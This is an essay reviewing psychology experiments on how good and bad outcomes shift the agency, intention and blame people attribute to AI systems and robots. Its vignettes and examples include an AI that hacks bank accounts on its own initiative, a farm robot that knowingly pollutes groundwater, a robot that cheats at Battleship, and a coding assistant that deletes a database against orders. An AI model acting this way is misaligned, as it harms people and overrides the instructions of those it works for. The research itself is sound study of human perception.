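# How success and failure change the agency people attribute to AI

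## Attributing agency to a machine, and how it is measured

In psychological research on how people see machines, agency is a system's perceived capacity to plan, choose and act for reasons. The perception may be wrong. People say that a chatbot decided something and, an hour later, describe it as a faulty product. In *The Psychology of Robots and Artificial Intelligence*, Gray, Yam and colleagues describe people as basically unsure whether machines are mere devices or near-equivalents of the humans whose work they take over. Philosophers disagree about what agency really requires, but that is a separate question. Psychologists ask what makes people credit a system with agency, and whether they credit it with more or less once they learn how its action turned out.

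*Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) uses a short story to isolate the effect of the outcome. Jarvis, an artificially intelligent robot that makes its own decisions, manages the potato fields of a farming company. It uses a new fertilizer to raise the yield, knowing that the fertilizer pollutes the groundwater. In one version, the season is dry, nothing dilutes the fertilizer, and many people in the area suffer serious health consequences. In the other, it rains heavily and nobody's health suffers. Jarvis has the same information and makes the same choice in both versions, so the difference in harm comes only from the weather.

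Whether Jarvis was equally an agent in both versions depends on what "agent" means. Calling Jarvis an agent could mean that it has a mind that can plan, that it polluted the water on purpose, that it caused the illness, or that it deserves blame. A reader can accept one of these and reject another, and researchers have measured all of them.

### Stories with one detail changed

Most of the evidence comes from vignette experiments, in which participants read a short invented scenario and rate those involved. Researchers write several versions that differ only in chosen details and assign them at random, so a difference in average ratings larger than chance would produce comes from the details they changed. Stuart and Kneer varied the agent (a robot, a human employee or a company), whether Jarvis knew about the pollution, and the season. Each of the 513 participants in the final sample read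 one of the twelve resulting versions.

It matters that each participant reads only one ending, because someone who sees both can notice that only the weather has changed and may adjust the second answer to match the first. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2021), in *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI*, instead gave every participant eight bail cases adapted from Florida court data, half with an AI program as advisor or judge and half with a human. The cases covered every combination of granting or denying bail and of the defendant reoffending or not. This design cancels out differences between harsh and lenient raters, but it shows participants what the researchers are comparing. In both designs the story states the facts, including what the agent knew, whereas people who judge a real accident seldom have that information.

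### What the questionnaires ask

The standard account of perceived mind comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007). The researchers asked visitors to a website to compare thirteen characters two at a time, including a five-year-old girl, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey covered one capacity, such as feeling pain or making plans, and respondents marked on a five-point scale which of the two characters had more of it. The researchers used 2,399 completed surveys to compute each character's average on each of eighteen capacities, then applied factor analysis, which finds which scores rise and fall together.

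The ratings varied along two dimensions, experience and agency. Experience, the capacity to feel, covers hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and seven other capacities. Agency covers self-control, morality, memory, emotion recognition, planning, communication and thought. The robot Kismet scored between the chimpanzee and the girl on agency and about level with the dead woman on experience, so a machine can rank fairly high on agency and near the bottom on experience.

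The two dimensions also correlated with different moral judgements. Across the thirteen characters, how much a character was judged to deserve punishment for causing a death correlated at 0.82 with agency and only 0.22 with experience (1 would be a perfect match). Reluctance to harm a character correlated at 0.26 with agency and 0.85 with experience. Waytz, Gray and colleagues accordingly tie agency to moral responsibility and experience to moral rights in *Causes and consequences of mind perception*.

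Researchers disagree about whether there are exactly two dimensions. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people’s conceptions of mental life*, call the two-dimension conclusion premature, and other researchers have proposed models with one, three or five. Part of the difficulty is that Gray and colleagues ran their analysis on averages for each character, so their factors describe how characters such as a robot, a frog and God differ from one another. People may divide up mental life itself in some other way.

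Later researchers used direct ratings instead of comparisons. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025) had 975 Americans rate 26 entities, fourteen of them AI systems, from 0 to 100. The AI systems' average agency ratings ranged from 22, for a robot puppy called Jennie, to 39, for Cicero, Meta's program for playing the strategy game Diplomacy. An adult human averaged 94. Two separate questions measured what the researchers call moral agency, asking how wrong it would be for the entity to harm a person and how far it would deserve to be held responsible for a negative outcome. Perceived planning ability and moral responsibility went together overall, but Tesla's Full Self-Driving car led the AI systems on moral agency at 55, well ahead of Cicero, which people had rated the best planner.

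These ratings concern a general capacity and are not responses to a particular event. Intentionality, by contrast, belongs to a particular act. Stuart and Kneer asked participants how much they agreed, from 1 to 7, that Jarvis knew he would pollute the groundwater, that he wanted to, and that he did so intentionally. They also tested whether people mean such words literally when they describe a robot. Participants saw "knew", "knew" in scare quotes, "had information" and "was aware" on one screen and could endorse each of them. The pattern of answers did not differ reliably between robot, human and company. This is some evidence against a purely metaphorical reading, but it is not decisive, because anyone who knows something also has information about it, and participants did not have to choose between the phrases.

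Causal responsibility is different again. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told participants about an AI system that hacked hundreds of bank accounts after a request from a user. Participants rated the user and the AI separately, from 0 to 100, on causality, blame and foreseeability, and estimated how likely the losses would have been without each of them. In the version where the user had ordered the hacking himself, the AI averaged 62 for causality but only 47 for blame, while the user averaged 82 and 87. A system can thus be a large part of how something came about and carry much less of the fault. (In this study "low", "medium" and "high" AI agency are features of the story, namely whether the human or the AI picks the goal and the means. They are not ratings that participants gave.)

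Blame and credit are negative and positive judgements of an agent for a result. Lima and colleagues asked about both, along with seven other meanings of "responsible", and most of these fell into two clusters. One cluster covered having a task, the authority and skill to do it, and a duty to oversee it. The other covered cause, blame, praise and liability. The duty to justify a decision belonged to neither. Participants gave humans clearly more task-related responsibility than AI programs, but blamed the two about equally. A survey that asked only "who is responsible?" could therefore find a difference between humans and AI or none, depending on which meaning participants had in mind.

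| What people judge | Wording | Scale | Asked by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agency | "To what extent can this entity make plans and work towards goals?" | 0 to 100 | Ladak and colleagues |
| Experience | "To what extent can this entity experience physical or emotional pain?" | 0 to 100 | Ladak and colleagues |
| Intentionality | "Jarvis intentionally polluted the groundwater" | 1 to 7 | Stuart and Kneer |
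| Causal responsibility | The agent's decision "led to the prevention of the re-offense" | −3 to 3 | Lima and colleagues |
| Blame | "How much blame, if any, does Jarvis deserve" | 1 to 7 | Stuart and Kneer |
| Credit | The agent "should be praised" for protecting the defendant's rights | −3 to 3 | Lima and colleagues |

### From cause to blame

In the path model of *A Theory of Blame* (Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe, 2014), these judgements build on one another, beginning when someone notices that an event has violated a norm. The observer next asks whether an agent caused it. If none did, the observer may be angry or sad, but blame has no target. The agent must also be able to understand norms and adjust its behaviour intentionally, which is why people do not blame infants.

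If an agent caused the event, the observer asks whether it did so intentionally. If the act was intentional, the observer considers the agent's reasons, and blame ranges from minimal when the reasons justify the act to maximal when they do not. If it was unintentional, the observer considers whether the agent had an obligation to prevent the event and the capacity to do so, which includes both foreseeing the event and being physically able to stop it. The observer blames the agent only if they find, or assume, both obligation and capacity. People need not go through every step, because a single fact can settle several at once. For example, people who hear of a school shooting do not doubt that someone caused it intentionally. Malle and colleagues acknowledge that there is little direct evidence on obligation, because most experimenters write stories in which the agent clearly had one.

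In the dry season on the potato farm, a reader will probably grant that Jarvis caused the pollution but may doubt that it was intentional, since Jarvis was after a bigger crop. Even when Jarvis knew of the side effect, average agreement that Jarvis wanted to pollute stayed below the midpoint of the scale for the robot, the human and the company. The reader then asks whether whoever runs the fields has a duty to protect the neighbours' water, and whether Jarvis could have used something else. If Jarvis did not know about the side effect, the reader asks whether Jarvis could have found out. A reader who thinks that no robot can understand a norm will stop much earlier and look for a person at the company.

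In this model, the outcome can affect blame at more than one point. In the rainy season there is hardly any pollution, so readers can object only to the risk Jarvis took. They may then blame Jarvis less without changing their view of what Jarvis knew and wanted. Alternatively, they may infer from the illness that Jarvis must have foreseen it. Only this inference changes how much of an agent Jarvis seems to be, and researchers can't distinguish the two processes from a blame rating alone. The model also starts from a violated norm, so it doesn't provide an equivalent explanation of credit.

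### Success that does harm

"Bad outcome" is also ambiguous. It can refer to the performance outcome (whether the system achieved its task) or to moral valence (whether the result was harmful or beneficial). In one version of Carro and Lagnado's bank story, the user asks only that the AI "generate money quickly", and the AI chooses hacking by itself. The hack succeeds as a performance but does serious harm, because the bank and its clients lose millions. A chess program that loses a friendly game through a blunder fails at its task but harms nobody.

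Doing harm and failing at a task could push ratings of agency in different directions. A system that gets past a bank's defences shows planning and skill while doing harm, whereas one that botches a simple job looks more like a broken appliance. The farm story varies only moral valence. Readers learn that the fertilizer is meant to increase the potato yield, but not how the crop turned out, so the results cannot show what people think of a robot that fails at farming.

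### Measuring the shift

The outcome effect is the difference between ratings of the same system doing the same thing when the result is bad and when it is good:

outcome effect = rating after failure − rating after success

When a study varies moral valence, harm counts as failure and a harmless or beneficial result counts as success. A positive figure means the rating is higher after the bad result. One would expect a positive figure for blame and a negative one for praise, but it is much less obvious whether ratings of agency should change at all.

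To find out whether people treat machines differently in this respect, a researcher needs the same two ratings for a human, and must compare the shift for the human with the shift for the machine. The numbers below are invented average blame ratings on a scale from 0 to 100.

| | After failure | After success | Outcome effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | 60 | 45 | 15 |
| Human | 80 | 60 | 20 |

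Failure raises blame for the AI by 15 points and for the human by 20, so the difference of differences is 15 − 20 = −5. Of the 20-point gap between the human and the AI after failure, 15 points are also present after success, so the failure ratings alone would exaggerate how much failure makes people go easy on machines. The comparison also assumes that a point means the same amount of blame anywhere on the scale. In proportion, both ratings are a third higher after failure (60 against 45 for the AI, and 80 against 60 for the human), so a difference this small can disappear when the analyst measures change another way.

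Some studies can't be used to calculate how much an outcome changes people's judgments. Every version of the bank story ends in the hack, so it can show how people divide causality and blame but not how the outcome affects either. Lima and colleagues varied the outcome, but they asked about blame when it was bad and praise when it was good, so the difference between the two ratings doesn't measure the outcome's effect on blame or on praise.

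An interaction is a difference between differences, and the farm experiment shows why it needs its own test. The season made no significant difference to blame when averaged across the robot, human and company, but there was a small, significant interaction between agent and season. When Jarvis had not known about the pollution, participants blamed the human and the company more after the dry season than after the rainy one. When Jarvis had known, they blamed the robot less after the dry season, which Stuart and Kneer named the inverse outcome effect.

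## The view that bad outcomes make people see an agent

The inverse outcome effect conflicts with a good deal of earlier research, in which bad results made people more likely to see an agent at work. Nicholas Epley, a behavioural scientist, gives an everyday example in an article by Chicago Booth, the business school where he teaches. A driver makes no inferences about a car that starts in the morning, but gets angry at one that won't start and treats it as though it had a mind.

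The argument for this view is that people look harder for an explanation when something goes wrong, and that they find an explanation more satisfying when it includes someone who intended the outcome. If both claims are true, an AI system should seem more like an agent after it fails or does harm than after it succeeds.

### Losses and unfair offers

Morewedge (2009), in *Negativity bias in attribution of external agency*, used games played for money. Participants in the first experiment played the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the offer is rejected, both get nothing. Participants had to judge whether their partner was a human or a computer, and they more often believed it was a human when the offer was unusually unfavourable than when it was unusually favourable.

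The pattern persisted in a second version of the experiment, in which the human partners had no financial stake in the game. This is evidence against greed as the explanation, which relies on a human gaining from a stingy offer when a computer does not.

In the next two experiments, participants gambled and judged whether another, impartial participant had influenced the result. They were most likely to suspect influence when they lost, although the experimenter had made the odds of winning and losing explicitly equal. *When Bad Things Happen*, an account of the research from Morewedge's own university, Carnegie Mellon, reports that participants were more likely to think another person had caused a loss than a win, whether they had expected to win or to lose. This suggests that the effect did not arise just because people generally hope to win and are therefore more surprised by a loss.

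These results are hard to apply to AI. In the ultimatum game, the computer was the alternative to an agent, so people who received a bad offer were less inclined to think they were dealing with a machine. In the gambles, the suspected agent was also a person. Taken literally, the results imply that someone who gets a bad result from an AI system will suspect a human behind it, such as an employee who secretly typed the reply or a programmer who rigged the software. Morewedge extended the idea to machines with an example, telling his university that people who lose an important file seem prone to believe their computer is out to get them, but none of the experiments measured this.

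If participants in 2009 thought of a computer as something like a pair of dice, they would take a bad offer as a sign that the computer hadn't made it. People who already believe that an AI system can pursue goals might instead suspect that the system made the offer on purpose. Morewedge's experiments cannot show which of these happens, because participants never had the option of attributing an offer to a computer that acts on purpose.

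In one related experiment, reported in *Agency Attribution in Infancy*, Hamlin and Baron (2014) showed six-month-old babies a mechanical claw that caused either a good or a bad outcome. The babies attributed agency to the claw only when the outcome was bad, and control experiments suggested that the outcome itself, not some physical cue in the display, was responsible. If so, the bias appears long before children could learn to blame computers for failures. But whatever babies attribute to a claw must be much simpler than the capacity to plan, choose and act for reasons, so this finding supports the general tendency more than it supports any claim about how adults see AI.

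### Why an unpredictable device seems to have a mind

Epley's stalled car is an example of a broader theory. Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, set out to explain when people anthropomorphise, that is, when they attribute humanlike motives, intentions or emotions to something that is not human. One of their three factors is effectance motivation, the desire to understand, predict and control one's surroundings. (The others are how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and the desire for social contact.)

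Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, suggests three ways attributing a mind to a device could satisfy this desire. It joins separate events into a pattern, as when someone says that a printer which jams on Monday and loses a document on Tuesday "doesn't want to work". It also seems to provide information, because knowing what something wants usually helps people predict what it will do next. And it lets people use what they know best, themselves, to reason about an unfamiliar thing.

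The main test of the theory, *Making sense by making sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010), began by asking people how often their computers malfunctioned and how much they thought those computers had minds. The more often the computers malfunctioned, the more mind their owners attributed to them. This is the closest the research comes to a direct link between a machine's failures and its perceived mind, but it is only a correlation. People inclined to see a mind in their computer might also notice its faults more or remember them better.

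The experiments that followed varied predictability. In three of them, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets or robots that behaved unpredictably than to ones that behaved predictably. The researchers also scanned participants' brains and found that unpredictable gadgets produced more activity in regions that people use when they think about other people's mental states. Epley takes this as a sign that people may be speaking more than metaphorically when they say a gadget has a mind of its own. The scans suggest that people reason about such gadgets somewhat as they reason about people, but can't show that anyone, on reflection, believes an alarm clock has intentions.

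In another experiment, everyone watched videos of the same robot, but the researchers paid only some participants to predict what it would do. Those participants anthropomorphised it more. Nothing had gone wrong, and the robot was equally predictable for both groups, so the need to predict its behaviour was enough by itself to increase anthropomorphism.

The theory's last step is that seeing a mind should make people feel more in control. Waytz and colleagues showed participants short films of a puppy, a set of moving shapes, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, and told them to describe two of the four in human terms and the other two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. It is unknown whether they really could predict them better, and Waytz asks whether the benefit is real mastery or an illusion of control.

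People's control over an object, as well as its predictability, affects whether they see it as an agent. Waytz describes an experiment by Barrett and Johnson (2003) in which people watched an electromagnet move marbles. Participants who operated the magnet rarely described the marbles as having intentions. Those who could not operate it, and lacked an explanation for the movement, did so significantly more often.

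All of this is good evidence that people attribute more mind to machines they cannot predict or control. It is weaker evidence that failure makes them do so, because a machine can fail predictably or succeed unpredictably. *The Consequences of Anthropomorphic and Teleological Beliefs in a Global Pandemic* describes the gadgets in the original experiment as performing their functions either predictably or unpredictably. An assistant that makes the same mistake with every spreadsheet fails predictably, so the theory gives no reason to see a mind in it. But people should attribute more mind to a program that succeeds by finding a brilliant chess move nobody expected.

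It is also unclear which kind of mind people attribute, agency or experience. Waytz and Young (2014), in *Two motivations for two dimensions of mind*, proposed that the desire for mastery directs people's attention to agency and the desire for affiliation directs it to experience. That would fit the present view, which holds that a faulty machine looks like an agent because people want to master it. But their study examined what people choose to attend to. Waytz and Young acknowledge that in earlier work, attributions of agency and experience correlated strongly, and the desire for mastery affected both similarly. The gadget experiments therefore show an increase in perceived mind generally, of which agency is a part.

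### Harmful side effects

The most famous evidence that badness changes how people see an action comes from a story that doesn't involve a machine. In *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (Knobe, 2003), some participants read about a company vice-president who tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits and also harm the environment. The chairman answers that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. They start the programme, and it harms the environment. Other participants read the same story with "help" in place of "harm".

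The chairman has the same goal, foresight and indifference in both stories. Yet 82% of the people who read the first version said he harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23% of those who read the second said he helped it intentionally. This is the side-effect effect, which many researchers call the Knobe effect. Knobe recruited only 78 people in a Manhattan park, but he found a similar result with 42 others who read about a lieutenant ordering soldiers up a hill. When the order moved the soldiers into the line of fire, 77% said he put them there intentionally, but when it moved them out of danger, only 30% said he did so intentionally.

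Later research has confirmed the effect many times. In the largest recent test, *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026) gave a shortened version of the chairman story to 2,295 people from a random sample of the German population. Of those who read about harm, 90.5% called it intentional, compared with 7.5% of those who read about help. This gap of 83 percentage points was larger than the 59-point gap in the Manhattan study.

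Researchers still disagree about the explanation. Knobe noticed that participants gave the chairman and the lieutenant a lot of blame for harm (4.8 on average, on a scale from 0 to 6) and little praise for help (1.4), and that those who gave more blame or praise were also more likely to call the side effect intentional. He suggested that the moral judgement comes first and influences the use of the word "intentionally". Others think that readers form further beliefs about the chairman's attitudes, beyond what the story tells them, and that these beliefs explain the answers. (Whether the answers involve a mistake is a separate dispute, and a later section takes it up.)

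The two explanations lead to different expectations about AI. If people call a side effect intentional because they condemn it, they should do so for any system they hold to moral standards. If they are inferring something about the agent's attitudes, the system must first seem capable of having attitudes, for instance of knowing about a river and not caring about it. Either way, a reader could decide that a robot polluted a river on purpose without rating its general ability to plan any higher.

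Kegel and Ghanem (2024), in *You Did That on Purpose!*, tested the Knobe effect with a human, a humanoid robot (roughly human in shape but plainly a machine) and an android (a robot that closely resembles a person). Participants judged bad side effects more intentional than good ones when the human or the android caused them, but not when the humanoid robot did. The researchers conclude that the Knobe effect will become more relevant as robots become more humanlike. In their statistical tests, none of the existing explanations of the effect accounted for the android result.

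The humanoid robot did not show the effect, which is an important limit on the view. Harm seems to make a machine look like a deliberate agent only if the machine already resembles a person to some degree. However, the contrast between the two robots needs its own interaction test, as in the farm experiment. It is also unclear where a chatbot belongs on a scale of resemblance to a person, since it has no body but writes much more like a person than most robots move.

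### A robot that cheats

Studies of cheating come closer to a person's experience of a machine, because people watch the robot misbehave. In the first of them, Short and colleagues (2010) had people play rock-paper-scissors with a robot. *Smart Human, Smarter Robot* (Ullman, Leite and colleagues, 2014) reports that players in that study found the game less fair and honest when the robot cheated, and tended to attribute more mental states to it. The 2010 study did not include a human cheat, so it could not show whether cheating leads people to attribute more additional mental states to a robot than to a person.

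Ullman and colleagues showed participants videos of the game Battleship, in which each player tries to sink ships that the opponent has hidden behind a screen. A player called Kevin, who was either a man or a small humanoid robot named Nao, played one honest game and one dishonest game. In the dishonest game, Kevin broke the rules by moving a ship out of the line of fire, then declared the shot a miss. Each participant saw either the man or the robot play both games, and rated Kevin from 1 to 7 after each one. The analysis included 179 people.

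| Rating of Kevin | Human, honest | Human, cheating | Change | Robot, honest | Robot, cheating | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intentionality | 5.02 | 5.81 | +0.79 | 4.91 | 5.29 | +0.38 |
| Intelligence | 4.68 | 4.48 | −0.20 | 4.95 | 5.22 | +0.27 |
| Trustworthiness | 5.38 | 1.88 | −3.50 | 5.63 | 2.36 | −3.27 |

Cheating raised ratings of intentionality overall. The increase was about half as large for the robot as for the man, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). Cheating also made the man seem slightly less intelligent and the robot slightly more intelligent, and this interaction was significant. Ullman and colleagues suggest that participants compared each player with what they expected of its kind. On this account, cheating at a board game seems stupid when a man does it, but few people would expect a robot to think of it.

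If that is correct, the robot's gain in perceived intelligence came from novelty and should fade once people have seen a few robots cheat. The researchers propose testing this with repeated games. They also suspect that the question about intentionality confused some participants. Participants rated Kevin's "intentionality" on a single item, with no particular act to judge.

The study does not strictly measure an outcome effect, because honest play and cheating are different acts and Kevin won in all four videos. The robot succeeded whether it played honestly or cheated, and people saw more intention when it cheated. The result supports the claim that wrongdoing makes a machine look more like an agent, but the study did not test how people see a machine that fails.

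It also leaves open which feature of cheating mattered. A robot that cheats to win does something unexpected, breaks a rule and disadvantages its opponent. A robot that cheats to lose still does the first two, but its opponent benefits. Litoiu, Ullman and colleagues (2015) compared the two kinds of cheating, and the title of their paper states their conclusion: *Evidence that Robots Trigger a Cheating Detector in Humans*. A cheating detector would be more specific than a reaction to anything odd a robot does, so surprise would not fully explain the earlier results.

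### Badness, surprise or a broken rule

The experiments vary different things, and the view looks more uniform than it is if one reads only their headline results.

| Comparison | Was one result worse? | Was it more surprising? | Did the agent break a rule? | What increased |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost or won gamble (Morewedge) | Yes, for the participant | No, the odds were equal | No | Belief that a person had intervened |
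| Unpredictable or predictable gadget (Waytz and colleagues) | Not necessarily | Yes | No | Mental states |
| Harmful or helpful side effect (Knobe) | Yes, for the environment | No, the chairman foresaw both | Arguably, by harming the environment | Intentionality |
| Cheating or honest robot (Ullman and colleagues) | No, Kevin won both games | Probably | Yes | Intentionality and, for the robot only, intelligence |

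None of the three features is present in every row. The gambles are the best evidence that a bad outcome is enough without surprise or wrongdoing, but the suspected agent there was human. In the gadget experiments, which did involve machines, surprise was enough without a bad outcome. In the chairman story, surprise cannot be the cause because the vice-president announces the side effect in advance, but badness and wrongdoing are hard to separate because most people think it wrong to harm the environment for profit. It seems likely that several processes are involved and that researchers have grouped them together because they often have the same effect.

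In many of the AI failures that people talk about, all of these processes would encourage people to see an agent. Suppose that a coding assistant deletes a customer database after its user has told it to change nothing. The result is bad, the user did not expect it, and the assistant has violated an instruction. Each process gives the user a reason to say that the assistant "decided" to delete the data. When a translation program gets the same idiom wrong for the hundredth time, hardly any of the processes apply, and the user will probably just call it a bad program.

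Harm may itself be surprising, which makes the causes still harder to separate. In *Exploring how harming and helping behaviors drive prediction and explanation during anthropomorphism* (2020), Harris, van Etten and Gimenez-Fernandez scanned the brains of sixteen people while they watched short animations in which one figure helped or hindered another. The figures were geometric shapes, computer-generated faces or invented objects called greebles, and all three kinds moved identically. The striatum, a region that responds when events differ from what a person predicted, was more active when the figure hindered than when it helped.

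The same researchers found that the effect of harm depends on whether people are explaining behaviour or predicting it. When participants explained what had happened in the animations, they used more anthropomorphic descriptions for harmful behaviour than for helpful behaviour. When they predicted what would happen next, they used more for helpful behaviour. This is a problem for the theory of effectance, which treats explanation and prediction as parts of a single desire for mastery. It also suggests that the owner of the deleted database might speak of the assistant as an agent when asking why it deleted the data, but much less so when deciding whether to give it access to the backup. The experiment used simple animations, so it would be worth repeating with a real AI system.

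Harris and colleagues cite contrary evidence from Khamitov and colleagues (2016), who found that people attributed less agency to agents that did harm than to agents that did not. They note that these studies used robots, avatars and corporations, which resemble AI systems much more than triangles do. They tentatively suggest that people need to think about a human wrongdoer's mind to hold that person accountable, but don't need to think about a machine's mind when it does damage if they assume that moral rules do not apply to it.

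The apparent reason for a failure also affects how much agency people see. *When robots appear to have a mind* (van der Woerdt and Haselager, 2019) compared robots that seemed to fail for lack of ability with robots that seemed to fail for lack of effort. People attributed more agency to the robots that did not appear to try. A robot that drops a box it could have held looks as if it had a choice, whereas one whose grip is too weak looks defective.

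## The view that AI earns more credit for good outcomes than blame for bad ones

Other experiments suggest the opposite, that people treat an AI system more like a responsible agent when things go well. On this view, people readily say that the system contributed to a good result, but after a bad one they treat it as equipment and look for a person to hold responsible. Most of the support comes from two experiments. One compares responsibility for avoiding a car accident with responsibility for having one, and the other, about the potato farm, compares blame after harm with blame when luck prevented harm.

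### An assistant that warns the driver

Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked whether people divide responsibility between a driver and an AI system that only gives advice. In their story, Alex is approaching a stop sign in fog when his new car's AI assistant, which uses radar to detect danger, warns him, and he follows its advice and brakes. In one version he avoids another car that has priority at the crossing, and in the other he still hits it. In further versions, an electrical fault has disabled the assistant and Alex brakes on instinct. The assistant warned him either by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel, but this made no difference to the ratings, so the researchers combined the two.

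Each of the 746 participants read one version and rated their agreement with statements about Alex and the assistant on a slider from −100 (completely disagree) to 100 (completely agree). The statements were about responsibility for the accident if there was a crash, or for avoiding it if there was a near miss. Participants rated the active assistant 86 points more responsible for the good outcome than for the bad one. The two averages were 1.64 standard deviations apart (Cohen's d), a very large effect for an experiment of this kind. Ratings of the driver differed by only 3 points between the two outcomes.

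| Average difference in responsibility, in points | Crash | Crash avoided |
|---|---|---|
| Driver: assistant active compared with inactive | −28 | −43 |
| Assistant: active compared with inactive | +47 | +137 |
| Active assistant compared with the driver | −68 | +14 |

When Alex avoided the crash, participants held the assistant about as responsible as him (the 14-point difference was not significant in the main analysis). In that scenario, an active assistant scored 137 points higher than an inactive one, but Alex scored only 43 points lower when the assistant was active, so participants were not dividing up a fixed amount of responsibility.

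Participants nevertheless agreed that the assistant was a tool, and neither the outcome nor whether the assistant was working significantly changed how strongly they agreed. This makes it harder to say what the experiment shows about agency. *The Social Role of AI Advisers* (Longin, 2023) uses moral responsibility to measure perceived agency indirectly, because people hold only agents responsible and would hardly blame a hammer for hitting someone's finger. By that measure, the assistant seemed much more of an agent after the good outcome. But if tools and agents are opposites, the tool ratings measure perceived agency more directly.

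The researchers see a conflict between what participants believed about the assistant and how they judged it, but there may be none if participants meant something weaker by "responsible". People say that a seat belt saved someone's life without thinking that it decided to.

### How much the car experiment can show

Longin and colleagues could have tested the seat-belt interpretation by comparing the AI assistant with ordinary equipment, but they made that comparison only for crashes. In a follow-up, 194 people read the crash story with powerful fog lights in place of the AI assistant. They rated the working lights 110 points less responsible than Alex, and whether the lights worked made no significant difference to either rating. The researchers conclude that people divide responsibility between a driver and a device only when the device uses AI.

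That conclusion is too strong, because fog lights don't just lack AI. They also don't detect danger or signal the driver to brake. A simple radar alarm would have been a closer match. Nobody rated fog lights that helped Alex stop in time, either, and people might well give ordinary equipment extra credit for a good outcome too.

Readers could also give the assistant more credit than blame by working out what its warning contributed, without being lenient towards AI. The assistant gives the same correct warning in both versions, and Alex obeys it both times. If he stops in time, the warning probably made the difference. If he crashes anyway, the warning failed to prevent the accident but did not cause it. The versions differ only in whether Alex's braking works, so the results cannot show how people judge an assistant that itself fails, for example by missing the other car.

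The experiment also lacks a human adviser. It compares a machine that gives advice with a human who acts on it, when the natural comparison would be a passenger who shouts a warning. There is reason to expect that people would favour the passenger in the same way. Longin and colleagues cite Palmeira, Spassova and Keh (2015), who found that people consider human advisers more responsible for good outcomes than for bad ones. *How responsibility attributions to self and others relate to outcome ownership* gives this "other-serving" bias as an example of a wider tendency to hold both oneself and other people more responsible for positive outcomes. Longin suggests that the bias comes from hindsight, because people think an adviser had more control over the result once the advice has worked. If hindsight also explains the 86 points, they may have little to do with AI.

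Another weakness is that the researchers ran the two outcomes as separate stages, with 388 people in the crash stage and 358 in the no-crash stage. They assigned people at random within each stage but not between stages, so the two groups could have differed from the start. This is probably a minor problem, because the groups were similar in age and education. Their ratings of the inactive assistant also differed by only 4 points, so the no-crash group did not give higher ratings to everything.

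The researchers registered their plans in advance but did not predict a result, because earlier findings conflicted. A difference this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and a pilot with 20 people had shown some sign of it. But the researchers came up with their explanations after seeing the result, and the finding depends entirely on one story about one kind of device.

### A robot that gets lucky

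The farm experiment is often cited alongside the car experiment, but Jarvis never does anything in it that deserves credit. In the "no harm" case, Jarvis takes the same risk and rain happens to prevent illness. The inverse outcome effect therefore compares blame for a risk that led to illness with blame for the same risk when it didn't.

Stuart and Kneer found a significant interaction between agent and outcome (p < .001), but it had a far smaller effect on blame than whether Jarvis knew about the pollution. The interaction accounted for 4% of the variation in ratings (partial eta squared = .040) and Jarvis's knowledge for 22% (.219), in each case after setting aside what the other effects explained.

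The drop in blame for the robot is also less certain than the interaction. When the robot knew about the pollution, the difference between harm and no harm was barely significant at the usual .05 threshold (p = .047). When it did not know, the difference was not significant (p = .078). Stuart and Kneer attribute the interaction exclusively to the robot, but harm also raised blame for the human and the company when they had not known about the pollution, and this must have contributed. The experiment gives good evidence that harm raises blame less for a robot than for a human or a company, but weaker evidence that harm lowers blame for the robot, a result the researchers did not expect.

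The ratings of what Jarvis knew matter more for the question of agency than the ratings of blame. In the versions where Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the human after the dry season (p = .027), but about the same amount after the rainy season (p = .910). This is odd, because they had all read that Jarvis knew. Some of those who read about the illness seem to have resisted the idea that a robot could really know this.

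In an early version of their paper, Stuart and Kneer suggested that this explained the whole effect, and that people blamed the robot less because they thought it knew less. In the published version, they call this a plausible hypothesis that needs more research. Their caution is justified, because the interaction between agent and outcome was not significant for knowledge (p = .102) or for wanting to pollute (p = .452).

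Stuart and Kneer also describe more direct evidence about perceived mind. Swiderska and Küster found that people attributed fewer mental states to robots that acted malevolently than to those that acted benevolently. Khamitov and colleagues similarly found that people saw less agency in agents that did harm. But Swiderska and Küster found an equally large drop for cruel humans, so the drop may reflect a general tendency to dehumanise wrongdoers. Cruelty and kindness are also different acts, so neither result is strictly an outcome effect.

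If the inverse outcome effect is real, it could cause problems for developers who train robots on people's spoken reactions. Stuart and Kneer warn that a robot that receives less blame when it does more harm might learn to prefer riskier situations. In their data, though, people blamed the robot much more when it knew of the danger, so most of the feedback would still discourage it from taking known risks.

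### Why people might excuse a machine after harm

Stuart and Kneer favor the explanation that people want a human to answer for serious harm. Blaming the robot may leave a responsibility gap, in which no person seems a fitting target of blame. People therefore play down what the robot knew and how much blame it deserves, and keep looking for a person to blame. When nobody has fallen ill, there is little to answer for, so people judge the robot much as they would judge a person.

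If this explanation is correct, people who excuse the robot should put more blame on its owner or maker, and they should excuse it less when someone has already accepted responsibility. Participants rated only Jarvis, so the experiment could not test either prediction. A smaller loss should also weaken the effect, since there would be less need to find someone to hold responsible. Stuart and Kneer propose testing a version of this prediction with economic damage that doesn't threaten anyone's health or life.

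The early version of the paper offers two more explanations, both of which the researchers later dropped. One is that people use blame to teach. After a lucky escape, they blame the robot so that it will be more careful in future, but after real harm they blame the human whose behaviour they consider the true cause. If so, people should have no reason to blame a lucky robot that they know cannot learn. But a robot that has just made people ill needs correcting at least as much as one that got lucky, so it isn't clear why people would stop teaching it.

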